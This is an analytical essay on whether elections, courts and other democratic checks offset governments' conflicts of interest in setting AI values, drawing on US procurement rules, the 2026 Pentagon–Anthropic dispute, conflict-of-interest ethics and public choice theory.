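# Does democratic accountability cure governments' conflicts of interest over AI values?

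## What stake does a government have in AI values, and what would cure it?

AI values are the standards that govern what an AI system will say, refuse and do, and whose interests it serves. Companies set most of them today by training models and giving them instructions. Governments have a stake in these values too, even though companies' profit motive is one argument for having governments set them instead. They use AI systems in offices and armies, they compete over the AI industry, and their leaders face elections in which voters ask chatbots political questions. A common reply is that these interests matter less in a democracy, because citizens, courts and legislatures can find out what a government is doing, stop it, and remove the government from office. This power is called democratic accountability, and people disagree about how far it can counter a government's own interests.

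In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix (2026) borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). He treats the AI system as the agent. The system can fail its principal because someone specified its objective badly, or because the principal cannot see what it is doing. Even without these problems, it can serve the wrong people, since developers, users, regulators and bystanders want different things from it. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides, and he considers this a question of governance more than engineering. His examples of delegation between humans include citizens and their elected representatives. A government that sets AI values is therefore the AI system's principal and the public's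 agent, and its conflict of interest lies in its duty to the public.

### Four routes to setting AI values

A state can set AI values by law, by the terms on which it buys AI, by informal pressure on developers, and by building models itself.

Law reaches furthest because every developer in the market has to comply, whether or not the government is a customer. A legislature can forbid an output or require a safeguard, and attach a penalty. US federal agencies may now ask a vendor to list any changes it made to its models to satisfy another government's regulations, so US officials evidently expect developers to make such changes.

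The United States has relied heavily on procurement to influence AI values. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that set two principles for the large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that agencies buy: they must answer factual questions truthfully, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, turned the principles into contract terms. Agencies had to include them in new solicitations and should treat those terms as material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor who refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum exempts national security systems, on the ground that other policies cover them, and only encourages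 agencies to apply the principles there.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a standard clause. Under the March 2026 draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's policies (Mondaq, *GSA's New AI Clause*, 2026). After heavy criticism from industry, GSA revised the draft in June and issued a narrower version on 28 September (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The new version drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). These terms cover only what the government buys, but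 a developer that would rather maintain one model than two has a reason to apply them to its other customers.

A government can also choose which models to buy by comparing them on what matters to it. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) presents a scorecard for this purpose, covering the quality, bias and efficiency of more than 30 models in Dutch. Officials who choose this way impose no rule on anyone, but they decide which values citizens encounter when they deal with the state.

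Officials can pressure a company informally, without publishing anything. An official tells the company what he wants, perhaps about how its chatbot describes a leader, and the company decides how to respond knowing what else the government could do to it. Informal pressure overlaps with procurement and law because its force comes from them. Pressure of this kind was part of the background to the GSA draft. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accept "any lawful use" without safety restrictions. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's main schedule of suppliers, and the dispute went to court.

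A government can avoid the argument with vendors by building its own model. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that training a model from scratch gives a government control over every aspect of the process, including the model's values. This is very expensive. It is cheaper to train an openly available model further on local data, norms and constraints. Their examples of building include Singapore's SEA-LION, Switzerland's Apertus and the UAE-backed Falcon. They draw partly on their own work on SEA-LION and Apertus, so they have been involved in the choice they analyse.

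### A conflict of interest needs no bad motive

Later American ethics guidance builds on the account of conflict of interest that the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote for doctors in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes his definition of a conflict as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what the job is for, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is something else that the decision-maker stands to gain, often money.

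A government can have a conflict of interest without acting in bad faith. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which develops Thompson's account for American medicine, treats most secondary interests as legitimate and even desirable within limits. They can create a conflict whether or not they sway a decision. *Principles* also explains why rules should not depend on motives, because outsiders can rarely establish them, trying to do so is intrusive, and people competent to judge a decision on its merits may be able to do so only after the damage is done. A minister's honesty therefore does not remove the conflict. He may sincerely believe that a neutral chatbot would agree with his party, and that belief puts his judgement at risk.

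Unlike the private interest of Thompson's doctor, a government's stake in AI values is mostly institutional, and nobody has to get rich from it. One part is the wish to stay in office. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed GSA's softer wording but warned in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that an administration with a political agenda could still read it broadly. Another part is military and police capability, which explains why a defence department would want a model that does not refuse orders. A third is revenue and industrial advantage. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA's final clause, in force from 19 October 2026, directs contractors to maximise their use of systems developed and run in the United States. Secondary interests are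 usually mixed with other aims, and this rule also has a security purpose, since it seeks protection from foreign control.

A defender of the state could go further and argue that defence and prosperity are not secondary interests, because the public wants its government to pursue them. The National Academies recognise a separate category, the conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests collide. For example, a doctor may have to choose between keeping an infectious patient's secret and warning the people around the patient, with nothing to gain from either choice. A defence ministry that wants a capable model may be in a similar position.

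The defence is weaker once the same ministry decides what the model may refuse to do, because some of those refusals are meant to protect people from the ministry. In *What are conflicts of interest and what can be done about them?*, Archon Fung recalls Charles Wilson, who left General Motors to run the Pentagon and said he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for the company, and vice versa. Officials who equate the government's strength with the public good make the same mistake, though theirs is more excusable.

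### Why a state cannot recuse itself

Ethics rules offer four usual remedies, all of them designed with individuals in mind: disclosure, divestment, recusal and outside review.

Disclosure lets people allow for the interest behind a decision when they judge it. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* says disclosure is popular partly because it is cheap. It can also backfire, because advisers who have warned their clients may feel free to give more biased advice. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest* summarises joint work by Thompson and Fung, who add that the public may never notice what officials publish, and that officials with safe seats can ignore complaints from those who do. Governments' broad interest in AI is well known, and the title of the 2025 executive order stated a political aim, but the contracts are harder to see. Lu and colleagues note that governments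 often keep the details of LLM purchases confidential, and they infer that more deals exist than the public record shows.

Divestment removes the interest itself. Jimmy Carter put his peanut farm into a blind trust before he became president. A state could likewise sell its shares in an AI developer, but it cannot give up its army, its police, its tax base or its leaders' wish to win the next election.

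Recusal removes a person from a decision without removing their interest in it. In 2002 New York City's Conflicts of Interest Board advised the new mayor, Michael Bloomberg, to stay out of all matters concerning his own company. This was workable because other city officials could decide those matters. A national legislature has no one to decide in its place. Declining to pass any law on AI values is itself a policy, because it leaves those values to the companies and to the state's own purchasing officers and generals, who will go on signing contracts.

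Judges have faced a smaller version of this problem. When a lawsuit concerns the pay of all federal judges, every judge who could hear it has money at stake. The courts then apply the rule of necessity, which Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, explains by quoting a court: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified."

Outside review leaves the interested party in charge but has someone else check its work. For American federal officials, the reviewers are the Office of Government Ethics, which has a staff of about seventy, and ethics officers across the agencies. Fung points out that the principal federal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president and vice president, and that Trump dismissed the office's director in February 2025, two months after the Senate confirmed the appointment. Those who review a government tend to depend on it for their appointment, their budget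 or both. Courts are more independent, but politicians choose many of the judges.

Accountability is meant to substitute for recusal. If a government with a stake in the decision cannot step aside, other people can at least watch it, block its actions and replace it afterwards.

### When constitutions let people judge their own case

An old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, holds that no one should be judge in his own case. It appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's code. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke invoked it against a college of physicians that fined and imprisoned unlicensed doctors, because the college's censors were "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. James Madison, in *Federalist* No. 10, extended it from judges to legislative majorities. Applied to AI values, the maxim seems to imply that a government should not decide what AI systems say if it has a stake in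 the outcome.

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Adrian Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. American public law routinely breaches it. Legislators vote on their own salaries, and in many states they draw their own districts. Judges rule on the limits of judicial power. Agencies decide cases they investigated and brought, under rules they wrote.

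Some of these breaches are unavoidable. If the federal courts do not have the final say on their own jurisdiction, the state courts will have it on theirs, and the bias will favour the state courts instead. An independent body does not always help, because politicians create it and can undo it. Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of an independent districting commission in 2011, and the governor claimed that the chair favoured the other party.

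Other breaches are avoidable but, Vermeule argues, worth allowing, because impartiality trades off against other goods. One is expertise, since people with a stake in a subject have the greatest incentive to learn about it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a state medical board judge charges it had also investigated, and warned that banning such arrangements would bring down too many procedures that worked well. Another good is independence. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, Madison thought it indecent for legislators to set their own pay, but he also objected to letting the states pay them. Alexander Hamilton warned that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The third is what Vermeule calls energy, meaning how much an institution gets done. An official with something to gain may act when a disinterested one would not.

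These considerations apply imperfectly to AI values. Armed forces know things about their own missions that no outside panel does. The leading vendors are often foreign, and a state that must accept a foreign vendor's refusals depends on that vendor. A stake can also give a government the energy to act. SEA-LION supports Burmese, Lao and Khmer, which many global models cover poorly, and a government with no stake in the region might never have paid for it.

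Vermeule's conclusion is narrower than his tone suggests. He argues that showing an arrangement makes someone judge in his own case is never enough to reject it. One must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm, and how biased the alternatives are. A government's stake in AI values is therefore not reason enough to deny it the decision, and the same is true of a company's stake.

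Vermeule also relies on substitute protections. The Convention let each house of Congress expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. It let presidents pardon traitors, but a pardon cannot stop an impeachment. In both cases the interested party keeps the decision because another rule limits the damage. Such restraints can be fragile. Vermeule gives the example of a local tennis tournament where players call their own lines. They call fairly because each needs fair calls from the other, but self-serving calls multiply as the match nears its end. Where a government sets AI values, accountability has to serve as the substitute protection, and whether it is strong enough is an empirical question that arguments about the maxim cannot settle.

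### Cure, mitigation and comparison

When people answer the charge that governments have a conflict of interest by citing elections and courts, they may mean any of three things, and participants in the debate tend to confuse them.

The claim may be that accountability cures the conflict, and that a government that voters can remove and courts can overrule will set AI values much as a government with no stake would. An older version of this idea appears in *Federalist* Nos. 10 and 51. Vermeule argues that, read together, they prescribe a set of equally biased rival institutions as the cure for a biased legislature, so that ambition counteracts ambition. He thinks this cure fails because nothing ensures that officials will defend their institution rather than the party that put them there, and nothing guarantees that a contest among biased bodies will produce an impartial result.

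People who say that accountability cures the conflict may mean only that it reduces the resulting distortion. This claim can be true even if some distortion remains. It is closer to the view of Thompson and Fung, who call conflict of interest a "chronic condition" that needs correct diagnosis and management. Researchers can test it by comparing governments under strong checks with governments under weak ones, or the same government before and after a check fails.

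Or they may mean that an accountable state is less conflicted than a company. This depends on the company as much as on the state. It could be true even if elections did nothing, provided that the profit motive distorted the company's judgement badly enough, and it could be false even where elections help a good deal. Gilad Abiri (2026) makes a related argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. He contends that companies that write rules for AI systems lack public authorship because no political community authorised them, and that in-house appeals boards can improve the procedure without filling that gap. But his argument is about who has the right to decide, and a body with that right can still decide in its own favour.

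The three claims need different evidence. A court ruling that blocked one self-serving order is evidence of mitigation, but it doesn't establish a cure and provides no evidence about companies.

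## Why might elections and courts make a state's stake less disqualifying than a company's profit motive?

Madison, in *Federalist No. 51*, assumed in 1788 that people who govern would have interests of their own. Angels would need no controls, he wrote, but men do. He relied first on "a dependence on the people" and then on "auxiliary precautions", meaning rival institutions with reasons to check one another. His reasoning supports an argument for trusting an elected government with AI values ahead of a company:

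1. Whoever sets AI values has interests of their own in how AI systems behave.
2. People with such interests hold back when others are likely to find out what they did and make them pay for it.
3. In a democracy, voters can remove the government, and between elections courts and legislatures can expose its actions and block them.
4. Those voters are the people who have to live with the AI values the government sets.
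5. Nobody has comparable power over a company. Customers, investors and courts can punish it, but mostly for other things.
6. So an elected government's interests will distort AI values less than a company's will, and they are a weaker reason to deny it the decision.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The fourth premise holds only within a country's borders, since foreigners who use its AI systems can't vote there. Most of the argument depends on how well elections restrain governments and whether companies escape similar pressure.

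### Two theories of what elections do

In 1973 the economist Robert Barro published a model of an officeholder whose aims differ from the voters'. The officeholder could use his position to serve himself, but he restrains himself as long as re-election is worth more to him than what he could take today. Political scientists call this the sanction model because it relies on the threat of losing office.

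In John Ferejohn's 1986 version, voters have less information. They see outcomes, which depend partly on luck, but not what the officeholder did. The best they can do is set a standard of performance and vote out anyone who misses it. A standard set too high leaves him no hope of meeting it, so he takes what he can, and one set too low lets him do the minimum. Ferejohn also showed that an officeholder can play voters off against each other when each considers only their own benefits, so voters keep more control by judging how the country as a whole is doing.

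AI values fit this model badly. Voters can tell whether prices have risen, but they would struggle to agree on what a well-governed chatbot looks like, and few could trace an odd answer to a clause in a procurement contract. They would need journalists, auditors or opposition politicians to do it for them.

James Fearon argued in 1999 that voters mainly use elections to pick good people, which political scientists call the selection model. He noted that the sanction model, in which the threat of defeat disciplines politicians, doesn't easily explain facts such as the popularity of term limits, which remove that threat. He also argued that voters undermine the threat once they think candidates differ in quality, because they will then choose the better prospect on election day, whatever standard they had meant to enforce.

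If Fearon is right, an election could protect AI values without anyone monitoring the government, because a good official passes up a selfish gain even when nobody is looking. This helps more with corrupt officials than with the interests a government has as an institution. A scrupulous defence minister wants an obedient model about as much as an unscrupulous minister does, so voters don't remove that interest by choosing a party for its honesty.

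### The restraint condition

A single inequality captures the core of the sanction model. It is a simplification: it leaves out luck, the voters' choice of a standard and the lower value people put on future rewards, all of which matter in the full models. An official refrains from a self-serving act when

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × value of keeping power > gain from the act

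Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to a government, and slanting the AI systems it buys is worth 10. If there is a 0.5 chance that someone discovers the slant, and a 0.4 chance that the government then loses office over it, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. That exceeds the gain of 10, so the government leaves the systems alone. If both chances are 0.2, the expected loss is only 4, so the government slants them.

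With these values, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of punishment must exceed 0.1 to deter the government. A high chance of punishment therefore deters little when detection is unlikely. If the government has only a 0.05 chance of being found out, it will go ahead even if discovery means certain defeat, because the expected loss is 5 and the gain is 10. Even certain detection won't deter it if voters wouldn't punish what they learn.

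The 0.4 in the first case has to be the extra chance of losing office because of this one act. That figure is generous, since few acts of any kind reduce a government's chance of re-election by 40 percentage points. A government that is going to lose anyway over the economy has little more to fear from a scandal about chatbots, and one with a safe majority may have little to fear too. Whether voters punish governments over AI at all is an empirical question.

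A judge who strikes down an order usually leaves the government in office but takes away what it hoped to gain. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a court blocks the slant before it does the government any good. The expected gain falls from 10 to 3, which is less than the expected loss of 4 from even the weak chances of detection and punishment, so the government has reason not to try. Courts can therefore make up for inattentive voters. But if voters will never punish the attempt, a court that only blocks the slant doesn't deter the government, which still has an expected gain of 3.

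A final term weakens the restraint. An officeholder who cannot stand again has no re-election to lose, so in the bare model his expected loss is zero and he takes any gain on offer. Real officials still care about their party, their reputation and staying out of court. Suppose those things are worth 30. With the stronger chances of 0.5 and 0.4, the expected loss is now 6, so the act that was deterred in the first term is worth doing in the second, even though the press and the voters have not changed. To deter it, the two chances would have to multiply to more than a third.

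President Trump signed the 2025 order on "woke AI" in his second term, which the Constitution makes his last. His party still faces congressional elections in November 2026, and a party that wants to govern for decades has reason to restrain a leader who will be gone in two years, if it can. Parliamentary systems mostly have no term limits, but a prime minister who expects to lose has similarly little electoral incentive to behave well. The selection model predicts fewer problems in a final term, since an official who was honest in his first term should stay honest in his second.

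### What can punish a company

The same condition applies to a company if we replace the value of office with the value of its business. Several groups, each with different concerns, can threaten that value.

Customers can leave a company or stay and complain, responses that Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Both were visible in early March 2026, after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to lift its limits on military use and OpenAI signed a deal in its place. According to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), downloads of Anthropic's Claude assistant rose, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began amending the deal after a backlash and admitted that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". This took days, while voters might have waited years. Customers can also leave over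 one issue, whereas a vote for a candidate covers dozens. Arguments for the state tend to omit both advantages.

Customers' freedom to leave is a poor remedy for other problems. They cannot punish a slant they don't notice, and they will reward one they enjoy. People who never bought the product, such as the targets of a surveillance system, have no business to take elsewhere. Customers also have influence in proportion to what they spend. The Pentagon, a customer with a $200 million contract, wanted fewer limits.

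Employees can also leave. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) recounts how Google pulled out of Project Maven, a military programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of its staff protested. Staff can punish a company for work that offends them as long as it has trouble replacing them.

Shareholders can sell their shares or vote out directors, but they mostly do so when profits disappoint, so they have little reason to punish profitable harm. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, worries about this because Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026 at a valuation near a trillion dollars. He thinks directors' duties to shareholders will count against any costly limit the company has set on the use of its models. He overstates the law, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and Delaware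 allows such a company's directors to weigh a public purpose against returns, but he may still be right that directors will face pressure against these limits.

Companies are easier to hold liable than governments, which are immune from many lawsuits. A court can make a company pay for an injury that a claimant can prove, but it can do much less about an AI system that nudges millions of people slightly towards one view, because none of them can show a loss.

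A board has the legal power to dismiss a chief executive overnight, but it can't always make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to quit and investors had pressed for his return.

Some AI companies have added structures meant to protect a public mission from investors. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 into a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation, which appoints its directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must put the mission ahead of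 shareholders' returns. The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change.

Structures like these can punish an executive who sacrifices the mission to profit. But no outsider can punish the trustees or the foundation's directors for misjudging the mission, and the foundation's board began with almost the same members as the company's. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Competition can also weaken good intentions. Gantt quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who explained the loosening of the company's safety policy by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

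The fifth premise is therefore too strong. A company can be punished in many ways, some of them faster and better targeted than an election, and the state can also regulate it, while a state has no regulator above it. But only elections give everyone in the country an equal say in whether to remove the decision-maker, including people who own no shares and have never used a chatbot.

Markets punish companies by degrees. A company that loses 5% of its customers will accept that loss for a larger gain elsewhere. A government that loses 5% of its voters may lose power or lose nothing, depending on how close the last election was. Elections can therefore be a stronger threat than markets when the contest is close, but they may be no threat to a government with a safe majority.

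### The right to decide

Someone could reject this argument about incentives and still want the government to set AI values, because citizens have a right to govern themselves. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish two kinds of reasons for democracy. Instrumental reasons concern results, such as better decisions when people have a say. Non-instrumental reasons hold whatever the results, for example because it is wrong for some people to impose their values on others. The paper compares letting affected people decide with letting experts in ethics decide. "Democratic" there means that affected people take part, which requires much more than an elected government. Anyone using its reasoning to support a ministry has to show that the ministry represents those people.

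The restraint condition is one instrumental argument for democracy, and Steingrüber and Baum discuss two others. One is that people know their own interests better than experts do, and the other is Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that large groups judge better than small ones. If three voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 65% of the time, and that chance approaches 100% as the group grows. But real voters copy each other, and there are some subjects on which they are wrong more often than right, where adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is a problem for people who want a vote because they doubt that moral questions have one.

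The non-instrumental argument starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer who builds values into an AI system cannot justify them to everyone by proving them right. The values may still be legitimate if the people affected have had a say. Steingrüber and Baum think this works best as an argument against coercion, and they list four things its defenders must show: that an AI system's values can coerce its users, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not avoid the coercion in some other way.

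They find problems with all four. Any democratic process needs rules about who votes and how, and some people affected may reasonably reject those rules. A process that everyone accepts may settle only the few points everyone already agreed on. Their main difficulty is with coercion itself. An AI assistant that refuses to buy you meat coerces you only if you have no other easy way to get it. If you can switch to another assistant or walk to the shop, you are no worse off than a customer of a vegan supermarket.

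A company with self-serving AI values may not be coercing anyone if its users can switch to a competitor. But a legislature that imposes the same values on every developer takes away that choice. States therefore need democratic authority most when they act by law, and companies when they are close to a monopoly.

Legislators have the right to set their own pay despite their conflict of interest, but having the right to make a decision does not make the decision impartial. Defenders of the state often move from believing that an elected government is entitled to set AI values to trusting its judgement, and they need the incentive argument to justify that step.

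### Who should set limits on military AI?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 brought both arguments into public debate. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop these limits and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused and was labelled a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

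Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence contractor Anduril and so has his own interest in the Pentagon's goodwill, took the government's side. In a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. His best point is that even simple-sounding rules need interpreting. If autonomous weapons are banned except for defence, someone has to decide whether it is defensive to protect an asset during an attack, or to park a carrier group off a hostile coast. Whoever decides is making military policy, and Luckey wants that to be someone the people can "elect and unelect". In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he said that commanders would otherwise have to check each operation against several companies' different rules.

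Luckey's point about interpretation is a good reason for a government to be careful about what it signs, but it does not show that signing is undemocratic. Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, notes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the Trump administration reviewed and accepted Anthropic's terms when it negotiated an expanded deal. Elected officials therefore agreed to the limits and later changed their minds.

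Jeremy Lewin, an undersecretary of state, stated the principle more formally in a post quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*. He wrote that technology deep inside the military must be under the "exclusive control of our duly elected/appointed leaders", and that the Pentagon could not trust a system that a company might switch off at any moment. Ball called this the administration's best statement of the principle. He thought the administration should act on it by cancelling the contract and saying why, instead of trying to destroy the company's business.

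Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with Anthropic's limits and calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power", but he objects that the public has no way to hold Anthropic to those limits. A new chief executive or board could quietly revise them. Anthropic probably cannot see how the military uses Claude on some classified systems, and judges would hesitate to stop a president's military operations over a breach of contract.

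Gantt also thinks private limits weaken public ones. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, and voters would have learned nothing about the administration's plans for military AI. He compares this with the 1970s, when a Senate committee exposed illegal surveillance by the CIA and FBI, the public was outraged, and Congress passed a law in 1978. In terms of the restraint condition, a private safeguard can lower the chance of detection by hiding the problem. But voters heard about this dispute because Anthropic refused in public. Gantt's history is evidence against quiet agreements between companies and governments, and it gives companies some reason to refuse publicly.

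Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of the criticism. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* reports that he conceded Anthropic is not a democratically elected body and said that Congress needs to act but "doesn't move fast". Both men ultimately want a statute, but they disagree about who should set limits until one passes.

Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, disagrees with Luckey. He accepts that the Pentagon may prefer suppliers who set no conditions, and that it could reasonably have ended Anthropic's contract and found a supplier that did not set any. He disputes Lewin's worry about a sudden switch-off, since the contract did not allow one, and says the government later accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome suppliers' conditions as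 a guard against a less scrupulous successor.

Wiblin's main objection is that "believe in democracy" covers both the claim that elected leaders decide what the military does and the claim that private citizens must help them do it or face ruin. He accepts the first but denies that it implies the second, which he associates with China and North Korea. In his view, a government's right to govern does not include a right to compel a supplier or to punish it for refusing.

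Luckey would not concede this. According to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People Who Don't Think the Government Will Take Their Company*, he defended compulsion outright and cited President Truman's order to take over the railroads. Democracies do conscript soldiers and requisition factories, so Wiblin's principle is too broad if it forbids all compulsion. But they usually do so under statutes that apply to everyone in the same position, and anyone who objects can go to court. Singling out one company after a failed negotiation is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because no legislature decided that a supplier who refuses a contract should lose its other customers.

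Wiblin also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies that restrict military use as to say that the military should use AI however it wants. He concludes that the public "actually wants these restrictions". The poll, The Economist/YouGov (2026), surveyed 1,563 adult citizens between 6 and 9 March and found that 44% backed the companies, 25% backed the military and 32% were not sure. The companies therefore had the support of a plurality, but not a majority. The wording also favoured them, because the question described the military using AI tools "any way it wants", while the Pentagon was asking for any *lawful* use.

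Other polls from the same weeks had similar results. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 53% supported a company's right to bar its AI from uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The campaign group Demand Progress (2026) found that 53% of voters thought the government should not be able to compel unrestricted military access. Luckey says these decisions should be in the hands of the people, and in the polls so far, people lean towards letting companies refuse.

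Luckey could answer that voters elect governments to make decisions, so a poll cannot overrule an elected government. That is a fair point about rights, but a government's incentives depend less on average opinion than on the opinion of its own supporters. The breakdown in YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) shows a wide gap between the parties. Democrats backed the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans, whose votes the administration most needs to keep, backed the military by 47% to 24%.

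## What does public choice theory say against trusting the state?

Public choice theory assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests in politics, as people do in markets. Madison assumed the same of rulers and relied on the people to restrain them. Public choice theorists question whether the people have enough reason to make the effort. If voters gain almost nothing by paying attention and regulated companies gain a great deal, a government can hold free elections and still set AI values for the benefit of a few.

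### The same people in both jobs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed that people keep the same motives when they move from the market into politics, an assumption economists now call behavioural symmetry. They were criticising their profession's habit of assuming that people in business served themselves, showing that markets therefore failed in certain ways, and handing the problem to a government that was assumed to serve the public. Buchanan summed up his and Tullock's view in the title of a 1979 lecture, "Politics without Romance".

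Symmetry means that officials and executives have the same motives, so any difference in how they behave has to come from the rules and rewards they face. This is why Buchanan put his hopes in constitutional rules more than in better politicians. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with experts on AI policy, two of whom brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. O was known as a critic of the technology industry. He then took a stake in Mistral, a French AI developer, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from regulatory requirements. He may have changed his mind on the merits, but under symmetry his change of job is enough to explain the lobbying.

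### Why a sensible voter ignores AI policy

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs asked what a voter gains by learning about politics. Knowledge pays only if it changes her vote and her vote then decides the election. At most, it is worth

chance of deciding the election × value to her of the better result

and she has to set that against the hours she spends reading. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American's vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose the better candidate's AI policy is worth $1,000 to her. Finding out which candidate that is would be worth $1,000 ÷ 60,000,000, or about $0.000017. This is under a hundredth of a cent. If she values her time at $20 an hour, it pays for three thousandths of a second.

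Downs called this ignorance rational because the voter isn't being lazy or stupid. Joseph Schumpeter had already observed (quoted on the economics site Econlib) that people put more disciplined effort into a game of bridge than into a political problem. In bridge, how well they play affects whether they win.

Almost nobody will read procurement contracts or test chatbots for a slant to gain a fraction of a cent. A customer choosing an assistant has more reason to research her choice, because she will get the one she picks. An hour spent comparing two assistants is worthwhile if the better one saves her two hours.

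In 2007, Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan replied to Downs that the calculation changes if the voter cares about other people. Suppose she thinks the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans. The total is $300 billion, so a 1 in 60 million chance of securing that policy is worth $5,000. The size of the country hardly matters, because in a larger country each vote is less likely to decide the result but more people benefit.

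This explains well why people vote at all, but it gives them less reason to study AI policy. If she values a dollar for a stranger as much as one cent for herself, the $5,000 falls to about $50. If an evening's reading makes her only ten percentage points more likely to pick the better candidate, the evening is worth about $5. She also has to choose a candidate's AI policy together with everything else the candidate stands for. She might still read out of curiosity or duty, but a government that wants to do something without her noticing has a fairly good chance of succeeding.

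### The few who gain and the many who pay

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to beat large groups with small ones. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 and brings ten companies $30 million each. Any of the companies would spend $1 million to keep the rule, while no citizen would give up an afternoon to save a dollar. Citizens could outspend the companies by pooling their money, but each would benefit from repeal whether or not she had contributed, so each has reason to leave it to the others. The companies have less trouble with this because there are only ten of them, so they can see who hasn't paid.

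Other small groups besides AI developers also have a large stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, healthcare providers, universities and the media, and that this is a further problem for a central AI regulator. Some of these groups would gain if AI systems refused to help people. If a legislature made chatbots turn away legal questions, lawyers would keep clients, and millions of people would each lose a cheap answer that they might never have known they could get. Lawyers could defend the rule sincerely, since bad legal advice does harm people.

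Organised interests already lobby on AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and nearly 170% more than three years before. The group's *Generative Influence* says the vast majority represent corporate interests. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the EU, technology companies spent €151 million on lobbying in 2025, 55% more than in 2021, according to Swissinfo's *Empresas de IA intensifican campañas de influencia para pesar en medidas regulatorias*.

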